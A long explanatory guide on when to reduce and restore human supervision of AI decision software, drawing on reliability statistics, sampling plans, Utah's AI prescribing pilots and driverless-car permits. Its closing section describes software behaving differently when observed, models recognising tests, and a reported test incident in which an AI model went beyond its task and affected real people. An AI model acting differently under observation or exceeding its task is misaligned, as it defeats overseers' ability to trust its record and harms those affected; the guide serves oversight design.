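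A moving average is simpler than the LC-CUSUM. The trainee passes once the failure rate over the last 50 or 100 cases is acceptable. Moulis, Duflos and Debourdeau (2024) compared the two methods by simulation in *Assessing two learning curve methods for detecting when a trainee becomes proficient*. The moving average needed a large block of cases to match the LC-CUSUM's accuracy, which delays passing trainees who are already competent. They still found it suitable in some settings, and a manager will find it much easier to understand.

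### Failures too rare to count

None of these tests helps with an error that would be disastrous even once. Suppose a rare error would send the entire customer list to a stranger and cost the shop $2 million. By the cost rule, a $2 review is worthwhile unless the error rate is below one in a million. The shop would need 3 million clean executions to show that the rate is that low, which would take 250 years at 1,000 a month.

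Engineers met this problem in aviation, where the rules in effect limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n formula, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level. Extrapolating from a falling failure rate still requires too much testing. Running several separately written programs together doesn't avoid the testing either, because that calculation assumes the programs fail independently.

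Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They also found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the reliability one can justify, but not by enough. Practitioners also accept this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by testing. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators require evidence of careful software development rather than statistical proof.

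A self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality for its maker to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. Bishop and colleagues cite a Bayesian analysis that reduces this to 69 million miles, but only for someone who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that target.

A little doubt about such prior confidence can outweigh everything else. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an engineer who is 90% sure that the risk of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission, with a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is

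0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

Nearly all of the overall risk comes from the possibility that the main claim is wrong. Strigini therefore recommends looking for backup claims that hold even if the main one fails. If the engineer could show that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 even in that case, the overall figure would improve a hundredfold. For the shop, blocking the software from exporting customer records is more useful than collecting another thousand refunds without an error.

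### Building confidence from past operation

Bishop and colleagues propose a more modest claim that a record can support. Extending the software's use for another month requires enough confidence that it won't fail during that month, not proof that it will never fail, and after the month there will be more evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the idea for aircraft. Flight tests might amount to only about 1,000 flights, far too few to justify confidence in the tens of millions that a successful type will make. But they may be enough to justify the first six months with a small fleet, and the evidence from those months then supports the next six with a larger one.

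The calculation starts with P, the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability q on each execution. After a clean past, the chance that the next stretch is also clean is

(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past)

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. That value is intermediate, because a frequent fault would already have appeared and a very rare one is unlikely to appear soon. The answer then depends only on P and on how long the future stretch is relative to the past one.

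| Next stretch, as a multiple of the clean past | P needed for 95% confidence that it will be clean |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

A shop with 1,000 clean executions and a P of 82% can be 95% confident that the next 1,000 will be clean too. If they are, it can extend the software to another 2,000 and then 4,000. The total risk over all stages can't exceed 18%, the initial probability of a fault. With a P of 50%, the first extension should be only 200 executions. As the last row shows, a claim about the distant future depends almost entirely on what the shop believed beforehand.

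This confidence lasts for less time if the fleet is growing. With a P of about 92%, a fleet of constant size that has run for one clean year can be trusted for five more. If the fleet grows at a steady rate from zero, the same record covers only about another year and a half, because more vehicles are on the road each month. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a two-year pilot with five vehicles is followed by production of ten new vehicles a month, and the period covered drops to 10 months when production starts. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year of production, and ten a month after that, keeps it above 15 months. The same calculation applies to a vendor that sells refund software to more shops each month.

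#### What the method assumes

The formula assumes that executions are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that future cases come from the same mix as past ones. Bishop and colleagues accept that frequent updates break the second assumption for self-driving cars on public roads. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later work in which operation before a change still counts if there are grounds to believe that the change was an improvement.

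The method also stops working after a single mishap, because P is the probability that mishaps are impossible. So it is suitable for the leaked customer list but useless for ordinary refund errors, which the shop expects every week.

The largest difficulty is finding a credible value for P. A substantial chance of no dangerous fault is believable for a simple mechanism, but not for complex learned software. An assessor can instead assume that failures are very rare, but then no clean record, even one of a billion executions, can show that the system is better than the assumed rate. Bishop and colleagues suggest that simple safety monitors in controlled environments could justify a high P. The shop's best candidate for a high P is a short piece of code that blocks any refund larger than the original payment. A programmer can check that code completely, unlike the software that decides the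 claims.

### Whether executions are independent

All of these calculations treat executions as independent, but learned software tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and just under 20% of the runs succeeded. If the runs had been independent, each with that same chance of success, the agent would have failed all eight runs on about 23 tasks and almost certainly would not have solved any task all eight times. In fact, it failed all eight runs on 83 tasks, succeeded in all eight on 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

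Stronger models also have weak spots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%.

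This drop alone doesn't prove that the errors depend on one another, because a model with independent errors on 3% of tries would get five in a row right only 86% of the time. It does show that one good answer is weak evidence that a whole series will be right. Better evidence of dependence is that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped far less than it did with text. The test exaggerates everyday error rates, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. But such errors would cluster in cases like a refund request with a photograph of a broken vase.

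A clean record can still bound the overall error rate when errors are clustered. Suppose the software always fails on photographs of glass and never on anything else. If the shop's 250 requests are a fair random sample of what customers send, the 3/n formula still holds for the overall error rate, because chance decides how many glass claims arrive. Bishop and colleagues accept independence as a tolerable approximation for rare mishaps, but require past and future cases to come from the same mix. However, the bound isn't reliable for glass claims alone, and it stops being valid overall if the shop launches a range of vases.

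Repetition does more damage. Suppose the shop produces its 250 clean executions by running 50 old requests five times each. If results were always the same for the same request, this would be worth only 50 executions, with an upper bound of 5.8% instead of 1.2%. A common approximation for partly repeated results is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per request and r is the correlation between runs of the same request. In the coding experiment, differences between tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the variation, so r was about 0.66. With that value, 250 executions are worth about 69, and the upper bound is 4.3%. The shop's software might have a higher or lower correlation, but at this level a record that seemed to clear the 4% threshold with plenty to spare no longer clears it at all.

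## Reducing supervision in stages, and restoring it

By June the refund shop knows roughly how often its software errs and how many of those errors its employee catches. It still needs rules for what evidence justifies reducing supervision, who decides, and when to restore it. The shop should write these rules before it looks at the record. A manager who has already seen a good month and wants the employee back on the telephones can easily choose a limit that the month happens to meet.

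### Promotion and demotion rules

Delaying a promotion only means some extra reviewing. But if the software has got worse, delaying a demotion lets losses continue. It therefore makes sense for a person to decide promotions and for demotions to happen automatically.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a system for professional work that follows this principle. Each skill has its own tier.

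| Tier | What the software does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Studies how people do the work, without producing anything | Guides what it infers |
| Sandbox | Writes drafts that have no outside effect | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Produces work intended for use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Does the task | Steps in when there is an exception |

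The first move, from observing to the sandbox, needs only a person's authorisation. For later promotions, Weber and Taneja divide the record into windows with the same number of outputs and set four conditions:

1. The correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. It is no higher than a fixed limit.
3. If the organisation has a reliable automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs scores above a threshold.
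4. A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

The software is demoted if either the correction rate rises above a separate limit or the system's measure of how unfamiliar the new cases are becomes too high. It then has to meet all the promotion conditions again, including a new authorisation.

Here is how the first two conditions would work in the shop, with windows of 250 requests and a limit of 3%.

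| Window | Corrections | Correction rate | Lower than three windows earlier? | 3% or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8.0% | | No |
| 2 | 15 | 6.0% | | No |
| 3 | 11 | 4.4% | | No |
| 4 | 8 | 3.2% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 6 | 2.4% | Yes | Yes |

The manager may promote the software after window 5. But if the manager waits for more evidence and the next three windows also contain six corrections each, the software no longer qualifies at window 8, because the count has stopped falling. Software that never needed a correction could never qualify. The condition tests whether the error rate is falling, but the shop needs to know whether it is low. The shop would do better to drop this condition and apply the limit to the highest error rate that is plausible given the record.

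The last promotion goes straight from approving every output to intervening only in exceptional cases, with no stage in which somebody reviews all the actions, or a sample of them, afterwards. Once people stop reading the outputs, they also stop correcting them, so the correction rate can fall to zero while the software gets worse. A demotion rule that depends on that rate will then never apply. Weber and Taneja rely on continuous automatic scoring to catch this. The shop should also have the employee keep reading a random sample.

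The error-rate limit for demotion should be higher than the limit for promotion, for example 5% against 3%. If both were 3%, software with a true error rate near 3% would move between stages every few weeks by chance.

Weber and Taneja distinguish three possible causes of a rising correction rate: the software may have deteriorated, the professional may have changed how they work, or the organisation may have changed its standards. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 without updating the software's instructions, the employee will correct many decisions that would have been right the week before. Closer review is still the safe first response, but the shop can fix this problem by updating the instructions, without replacing the model.

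The evidence for the whole design is slight. Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one language model wrote answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned a professional's material into structured guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to a different way of producing answers. The pilot measured the quality of answers but didn't promote or demote anything, so it provides no evidence on whether the rules would do so at the right time.

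### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories have used a simpler rule for decades. Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published it in 1943, in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are free of errors.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random.
3. As soon as a checked item has an error, go back to step 1.

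Let p be the error rate and q = 1 − p. On average, a period of full checking lasts

u = (1 − q^i) / (p × q^i)

items, and a period of sampling lasts

v = 1 / (f × p)

items. The employee checks all of the first period and a fraction f of the second, so the share of all items that the employee checks is

F = (u + f × v) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f) × q^i)

With i = 100, f = 10% and an error rate of 1%, full checking lasts 173 decisions on average and sampling lasts 1,000, of which the employee reads 100. The employee therefore reads 273 out of 1,173 decisions, or 23%. If they correct every error they read, the share of decisions that go out with an error is p × (1 − F), where p is the error rate and F is the share of decisions read.

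| True error rate | Average period of full checking | Average period of sampling | Share checked | Errors that get through, per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 10,000 | 11% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 173 | 1,000 | 23% | 7.7 |
| 2% | 327 | 500 | 46% | 10.9 |
| 5% | 3,358 | 200 | 95% | 2.5 |

The shop does not need to know the error rate to use the plan. Bad software seldom makes 100 correct decisions in a row, so it stays under full checking nearly all the time. When it passes by luck, the sample usually catches it within a few hundred decisions. Errors go out most often when the software's error rate is about 2%, and even then only about 1.1% of decisions go out with an error in the long run.

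If the software's true error rate is 1%, the plan costs the shop about $850 a month, made up of $466 for review and $384 for errors that get through. Having no review would cost only $500, so the shop pays an extra $350 a month for protection against a bad update. If an update raises the error rate to 10%, the employee soon reviews nearly everything under the plan, which costs about $2,000 a month, compared with $5,000 for errors if nothing were reviewed.

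These figures assume that the employee notices every error in the decisions they check. If the employee catches only 70% of those errors, the share of decisions checked for software with a 5% error rate falls from 95% to 80%, because missed errors don't interrupt the clean run or end the sampling. The number of errors that get through rises from 2.5 to 22 per 1,000 decisions. The shop can measure the employee's catch rate by planting errors.

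Returning to full checking after a single error can also be too strict for a task where the shop expects a few errors a month. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey published a gentler version, in which sampling continues after the first error but full checking resumes if a second follows soon afterwards.

Unlike Weber and Taneja's design, Dodge's plan promotes automatically. This is acceptable for small refunds, because a mistaken promotion is short-lived and costs little. For claims above $300, a manager should authorise the first move to sampling.

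### The Utah prescribing pilots

The most complete real example of staged supervision comes from Utah, where software renews prescriptions and, since October 2026, prescribes acne medicines. A state office can temporarily waive a rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The contracts are public and state how supervision should decrease.

#### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic, a telehealth company, may renew 30-, 60- or 90-day prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The software compares this information with a national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician. According to Nonalgorithmic's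 *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), about 190 medicines are eligible and a renewal costs $4.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed their contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, in October 2025. In phase 1, physicians review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase 2, they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone to the pharmacy. In phase 3, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The contract also names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no figure the software has to reach.

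The state later changed the rule for leaving phase 1. Doctronic now needs 250 filled prescriptions within a group of medicines before that group can advance, and the state must still approve the move, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Before the change, 250 prescriptions in total were enough. (In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had already given the figure as 250 per class, which was not what the signed contract required.)

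The change is a clear improvement. 250 prescriptions spread over 190 medicines average little more than one each. If 200 of them had been for blood pressure and five for blood thinners, the software could have started to renew blood thinners without prior review after only five cases. The separate counts also slow the pilot considerably. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the software completed fewer than 600 of them, according to figures Nonalgorithmic takes from a report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. That is enough for at most two groups to reach 250.

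In July the company hoped to remove physicians from the process soon, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a summary of an Associated Press report. In October a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). There has been no public sign of a move to phase 2 since then.

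It is less clear whether the state has extended the contract. The original term ended in October 2026, and the state had to make a new decision to continue it. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running under such an agreement. That suggests an extension, but neither the state's question-and-answer page nor Nonalgorithmic's articles record one.

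#### The first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state published after five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%.

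Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals and escalate the other 280. Physicians would want more information about 65 of the renewals, and 193 of the escalations would be justified. The software would therefore escalate three-quarters of the roughly 258 requests that physicians thought needed more care. In phase 2, those 65 renewals would reach the pharmacy before a physician had looked at them.

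Most of these disagreements may not be dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic itself had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results, and the later figures are more worrying. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the software over safety. If those reviews covered the renewals the software completed, that is at least 2% of them. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events.

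The agreement rate can also miss errors, because physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the software and the physician could agree and both be wrong.

#### Nolla Health

The state set stricter terms for Nolla Health, whose app examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla's stages, which are shorter than Doctronic's.

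| Form of review | Doctronic, original contract | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| A monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

Unlike Doctronic's contract, Nolla's terms include numerical conditions. In the first stage, two physicians independently check each prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Before the first promotion, physicians must agree with at least 95% of the software's prescriptions. Doctronic's software, at 91%, would not meet that threshold. Nolla's software must also not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18 that requires the software to block the request or hand it over.

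With only 100 patients, though, the test is fairly easy to pass by luck. If physicians would disagree with the software 8% of the time in the long run, it still has an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement. The hard-stop requirement may be even weaker. If ten of the 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the software catches all ten, it could still miss a quarter of such patients in general. The state refers to "hundreds of cases", which would help, and Nolla could also test its hard stops on thousands of invented patients.

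Nolla's terms also require the company to report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and its software then returns to full physician review. Doctronic's contract allows the state to amend or end the pilot but lists no event that automatically restores full review.

The state approved two other pilots at the same time. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI, which handles refills, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor exercises. Both start with review by a licensed professional and need written approval from regulators to reduce it.

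#### The dispute with physicians

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board complained that nobody had consulted it and argued that renewing a prescription means reassessing the patient. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had told a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

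A day later, the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal in phase 1. It also said that medical professionals had examined the plan before it started, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Phase 2 would begin only after the software had proved consistently safe. Physicians would then review renewals soon after they were issued, and later review only a random sample. This was a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, but the response didn't specify how safe the software had to be before prior review could end.

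Other critics made the medical argument in more detail. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) pointed out that a patient's condition may have changed, blood tests may be overdue and a new medicine may interact with the old one. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found no evidence in the public documents that the software could see laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The contract does require the software to ask patients whether they have had the necessary tests, but a patient's answer is weaker evidence than the result. The first results support the critics on this point, since missing laboratory results were among the reasons physicians gave for withholding agreement.

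The American Medical Association objects more broadly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI tools that practise medicine on their own should meet the same high standards as humans, and that he doesn't think they can. The state can reply that a staged pilot is a way to find out, provided that it allows supervision to be restored as well as reduced.

Who is accountable is also disputed. The state stresses that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but under Doctronic's contract, the licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the software. Although patients can still sue, the physician's name gives less assurance of careful supervision than it appears to.

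The state has made some concessions. It removed the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from Doctronic's list. The board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the state, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

#### What counts as meaningful review

In November 2026 the state published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session and asked for comments. As Nonalgorithmic explains, review is meaningful under the draft only if a licensed provider assesses each output for the patient concerned before that patient receives it, and is free to alter or refuse it. Five arrangements don't count:

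- checking only a sample
- reading outputs that patients have already received
- confirming merely that the software worked or that somebody filled in the paperwork
- sending each output automatically unless a clinician intervenes
- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case

Of the five levels of supervision in this guide, only the two heaviest could qualify. Reading all of the day's decisions in the evening does not qualify, however careful the reader is. Nor does a 30-second chance to cancel each action, because an inattentive clinician would let everything through.

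The last exclusion is the most ambitious because it covers approval from habit. It doesn't specify a number of outputs or minutes, so hospitals themselves would have to show that their reviewers have enough time. The requirement that reviewers be well enough informed might also affect Doctronic's first phase, if physicians can't see the laboratory results they need.

Under this draft, software promoted to act before a clinician has reviewed its output could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. Whoever controls it, including the developer, could be sued for malpractice in the same way as a health care provider. The draft therefore still allows lighter supervision, but moves more of the responsibility to the organisations that choose it.

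### Driverless cars

California also supervises driverless cars in stages. A company needs one permit to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. In October 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

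A demotion can also cover only part of a task. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to drive on city streets, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, and it could also cite 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The regulator acted on how the cars had behaved on freeways, without waiting for a crash there. The refund shop could similarly require approval again for damage claims without changing how it handles late parcels.

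### Restoring supervision

#### Triggers

The shop should decide in advance when to return to closer supervision, because nobody wants to say in a busy week that the employee has to read everything again.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| One serious error, such as a payment to an impostor | Approval before each action for that kind of request, from the same day |
| Correction rate in the sample above the demotion limit | Full review of that kind of request |
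| New version of the software | A test on old requests, then full review of the first live ones |
| New products or a new kind of fraud | Full review of the requests affected |
| Sudden rise or fall in the cases that the software flags | A larger sample |
| Employee misses more planted errors | No promotions until the catch rate recovers |

Closer review protects only future customers. When the employee finds a new kind of error in the sample, they should also check the unread decisions of that kind made since the last clean sample. Reviewing 200 of them costs $400 and may recover some of the money.

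#### How long a sample takes to detect a problem

If the employee reads a random fraction f of the decisions, each error has a chance f of being among them. On average, 1/f errors occur up to and including the first one the employee reads. That is about ten errors with a 10% sample and about 20 with a 5% sample. The error rate affects how quickly these errors accumulate, but not their average number. If the employee also misses 30% of the errors they read, about 29 errors occur with a 5% sample by the time they catch one.

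Twenty errors at $50 each cost $1,000, which the shop can afford, but at $5,000 each they would cost $100,000. The sample should therefore be larger for kinds of request where errors are expensive, even when the software handles them well. The same arithmetic applies in medicine. With a monthly review of 5% of Doctronic's renewals, about 20 patients would receive a bad renewal before the review found one, and the first of them might have been taking the medicine for several weeks by then.

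One error in the sample doesn't prove that the software has got worse. Suppose the employee reads 50 of the month's 1,000 decisions, and the shop restores closer supervision if more than 5% of them are wrong, which means three or more errors. If the true error rate jumps to 8%, this rule has a 77% chance of detecting the change in the first month. But if the rate stays at a harmless 2%, the rule still triggers closer supervision in about 8% of months, and has a 62% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

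A larger sample makes both mistakes less likely. The shop can also use the standard CUSUM chart, which adds up the evidence from month to month, so a few bad results in June still count in July. Complaints and chargebacks are also worth watching because they can arrive before the next monthly sample, though they will mostly reveal wrong refusals.

#### Checking again after an update

An update is the only trigger the shop can anticipate. The shop should ask the vendor for notice of every change and the right to keep running the old version. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep" in the Utah pilot. She meant that once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the first version received. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record which version of each tool is running.

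The shop can first run the new version on old requests with known answers. If it does well, the shop can give it 10% of the live requests under full review, while the old version handles the rest at its existing level of review. The employee reads about 100 decisions by the new version in the first month. If the employee finds a problem, the shop can send that 10% back to the old version at once, which it couldn't do if the vendor had replaced the software overnight.

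#### People who can still do the work

All these rules depend on somebody being available to take over. After a promotion to sampling, the employee reads two or three decisions a day. A demotion raises this to about 50, and by then the shop may have given the employee other work or eliminated the post. The shop should decide beforehand who would do the extra reviewing. If nobody can, the shop will have to make customers wait or stop accepting some kinds of claim online until the software is reliable again.

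The employee may also have become worse at the job. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators who only monitor an automatic system lose the skills to run the plant by hand because they no longer practise them. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

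A study of colonoscopy suggests that experts can lose skill quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out possible growths during the examination. In examinations performed without the software, physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

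The study compared two periods and did not assign physicians at random to use the software, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The physicians still performed every examination themselves and only had help with spotting growths, so they got much more practice than an employee who has stopped deciding refunds.

The shop can preserve the skill with little extra work by having the employee decide some requests each month before seeing the software's answer. Fifty requests would provide regular practice, and the employee's decisions would also serve as a blind check on the software. The requests should include damage claims and possible forgeries as well as late parcels, because the shop would most need a person for those cases. New employees need more of this practice than experienced ones, because somebody hired after the promotion has never had to decide refunds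 without the software.

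## Why a good supervised record may not hold without supervision

Someone who stops supervising the software is inferring that it will do well unsupervised because it did well while supervised. That conclusion follows only if four further premises are true.

1. The software produced the good results itself, without much help from the supervisor.
2. The cases it will handle alone resemble the cases in the record.
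3. The software stays the same.
4. The software works the same way whether or not anyone seems to be checking.

A longer supervised record gives a more precise error rate for supervised work, but it can't make up for a false assumption that the shop will get the same rate without supervision. Ending supervision can itself make that assumption false, because it changes what the software receives and who deals with it.

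### The supervisor's share of the record

Suppose the refund software gets 5% of decisions wrong and the employee catches 90% of the errors before any money moves. In a month of 1,000 decisions, the software makes 50 errors, the employee corrects 45, and the other five cost the shop $250 in total. A manager who looks only at the delivered results sees an error rate of 0.5%, far below the 4% at which review pays for itself. But ending the review would save the shop only $2,000 a month in reviewing and add $2,250 in errors. If each error cost $500 instead of $50, ending the review would leave the shop $20,500 a month worse off.

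The manager could try to work backwards from the delivered results:

software's error rate = delivered error rate / (1 − catch rate)

But the answer depends heavily on the catch rate, which the shop knows only roughly. The correction rate is a much safer starting point, because the shop itself divides it by the catch rate.

| Catch rate | Software's error rate, if 0.5% of delivered decisions are wrong | Software's error rate, if the employee corrects 4.5% |
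|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 10% | 4.7% |

Employees sometimes help the software in ways that the log doesn't record as corrections. If an employee fills in a missing order number before the software starts, or answers its question halfway through, the log will look as if the software succeeded alone. One sign of this is that results get worse when a particular employee is on holiday. Another is a wide gap between the software's first proposals and what customers receive.

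The best remedy is to save each proposal before anyone edits it and score that version. This isn't enough for work with many steps, because a correction at step two improves everything after it. The shop then also needs some runs without help, holding the payment until the employee has checked the result. Liu and colleagues likewise tested their robots without an operator's help.

### How autonomy changes the cases

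While the employee is reviewing everything the software does, staff may handle the awkward requests themselves. Suppose the software handles 900 ordinary requests a month and errs in 2% of them, but would err in 30% of the 100 awkward ones. Its record shows a 2% error rate. Once the staff move to other work, the software receives all 1,000 requests and makes 48 errors, or 4.8%. The software is no worse than before, but its error rate is now high enough to justify the expense of review.

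After a good record, the shop may also be tempted to hand over larger claims. Each error on these costs more, so an error rate that was acceptable for small claims may be too high.

Fraudsters respond when supervision is withdrawn. Suppose a forged receipt fools the software half the time, and the employee catches nine in ten of the forgeries that do. A forger then succeeds once in 20 attempts, so few will bother, but without the employee half of all attempts succeed. The supervised record contains few forgeries partly because supervision made them unprofitable, so you can't use it to predict how many will arrive later. Honest people adapt too, as customers learn which wording gets a quick refund, and warehouse staff may stop adding notes about damaged stock if they think nobody reads them.

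These changes often show in the requests before they show in the error rate. The shop should watch for more claims just under the limit, more new accounts, and unrelated customers using the same phrases. It should also change one condition at a time, such as the amount or the kind of claim, and check a random sample of the added cases.

The shop could test the software by withdrawing supervision from a random tenth of its requests. This would show whether the software had depended on the employee's help, but fraudsters may not notice a change that affects one request in ten, in which case the trial would underestimate the eventual fraud. Paying someone to attack the software would help to find weaknesses that the trial missed, and a daily limit on automatic payments would limit the losses from attacks that nobody thought of.

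### How the software changes

The shop can test an announced update before using it. New tools and accumulated memory are harder to notice, because the version number may stay the same.

Suppose the software tends to be too generous with angry customers. This does little harm while it can only write apologies, but becomes expensive once the shop lets it issue vouchers. The earlier record contains no voucher errors because the software couldn't issue vouchers then.

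The software's memory can change its behaviour even when neither the shop nor the vendor changes anything. Suppose the software keeps notes from earlier cases, wrongly records that one courier's tracking page shows every delivery a day late, and applies this note to every claim about that courier. An employee reading each decision might have noticed the first mistake and deleted the note. Once supervision ends, the note stays and the errors accumulate.

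The clearest sign that the system has changed is that an old request gets a different answer in September than it did in June. The shop should therefore rerun a fixed set of old requests every month, once with the current memory and once with the memory empty. If only the answers given with the current memory have changed, the memory is the likely cause. If both sets have changed, the shop should look for an update or an altered tool. It should also log the version number, tools, instructions and memory used for each decision.

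AI developers have the same problem with each new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models, including misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developer didn't intend. It argues partly from experience with earlier models, which it says makes severe, undiscovered misalignment in the current ones unlikely. Earlier models are a reasonable starting point, but they are weak evidence about a much more capable model. The report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

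### Behaviour under observation

Software can behave differently under observation without any intention to deceive. Suppose every careful decision in the refund software's training data carried the label "awaiting approval". The software might learn to check the customer's identity when the label is present and to skip the check otherwise. If the shop had approved every action so far, the record would be excellent, and the shop could not detect the problem from it.

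Current language models can also recognise that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran into this problem after an incident in July 2026. In nine of 43 test runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By design, the test allowed internet access and ran with some safeguards switched off, so this rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

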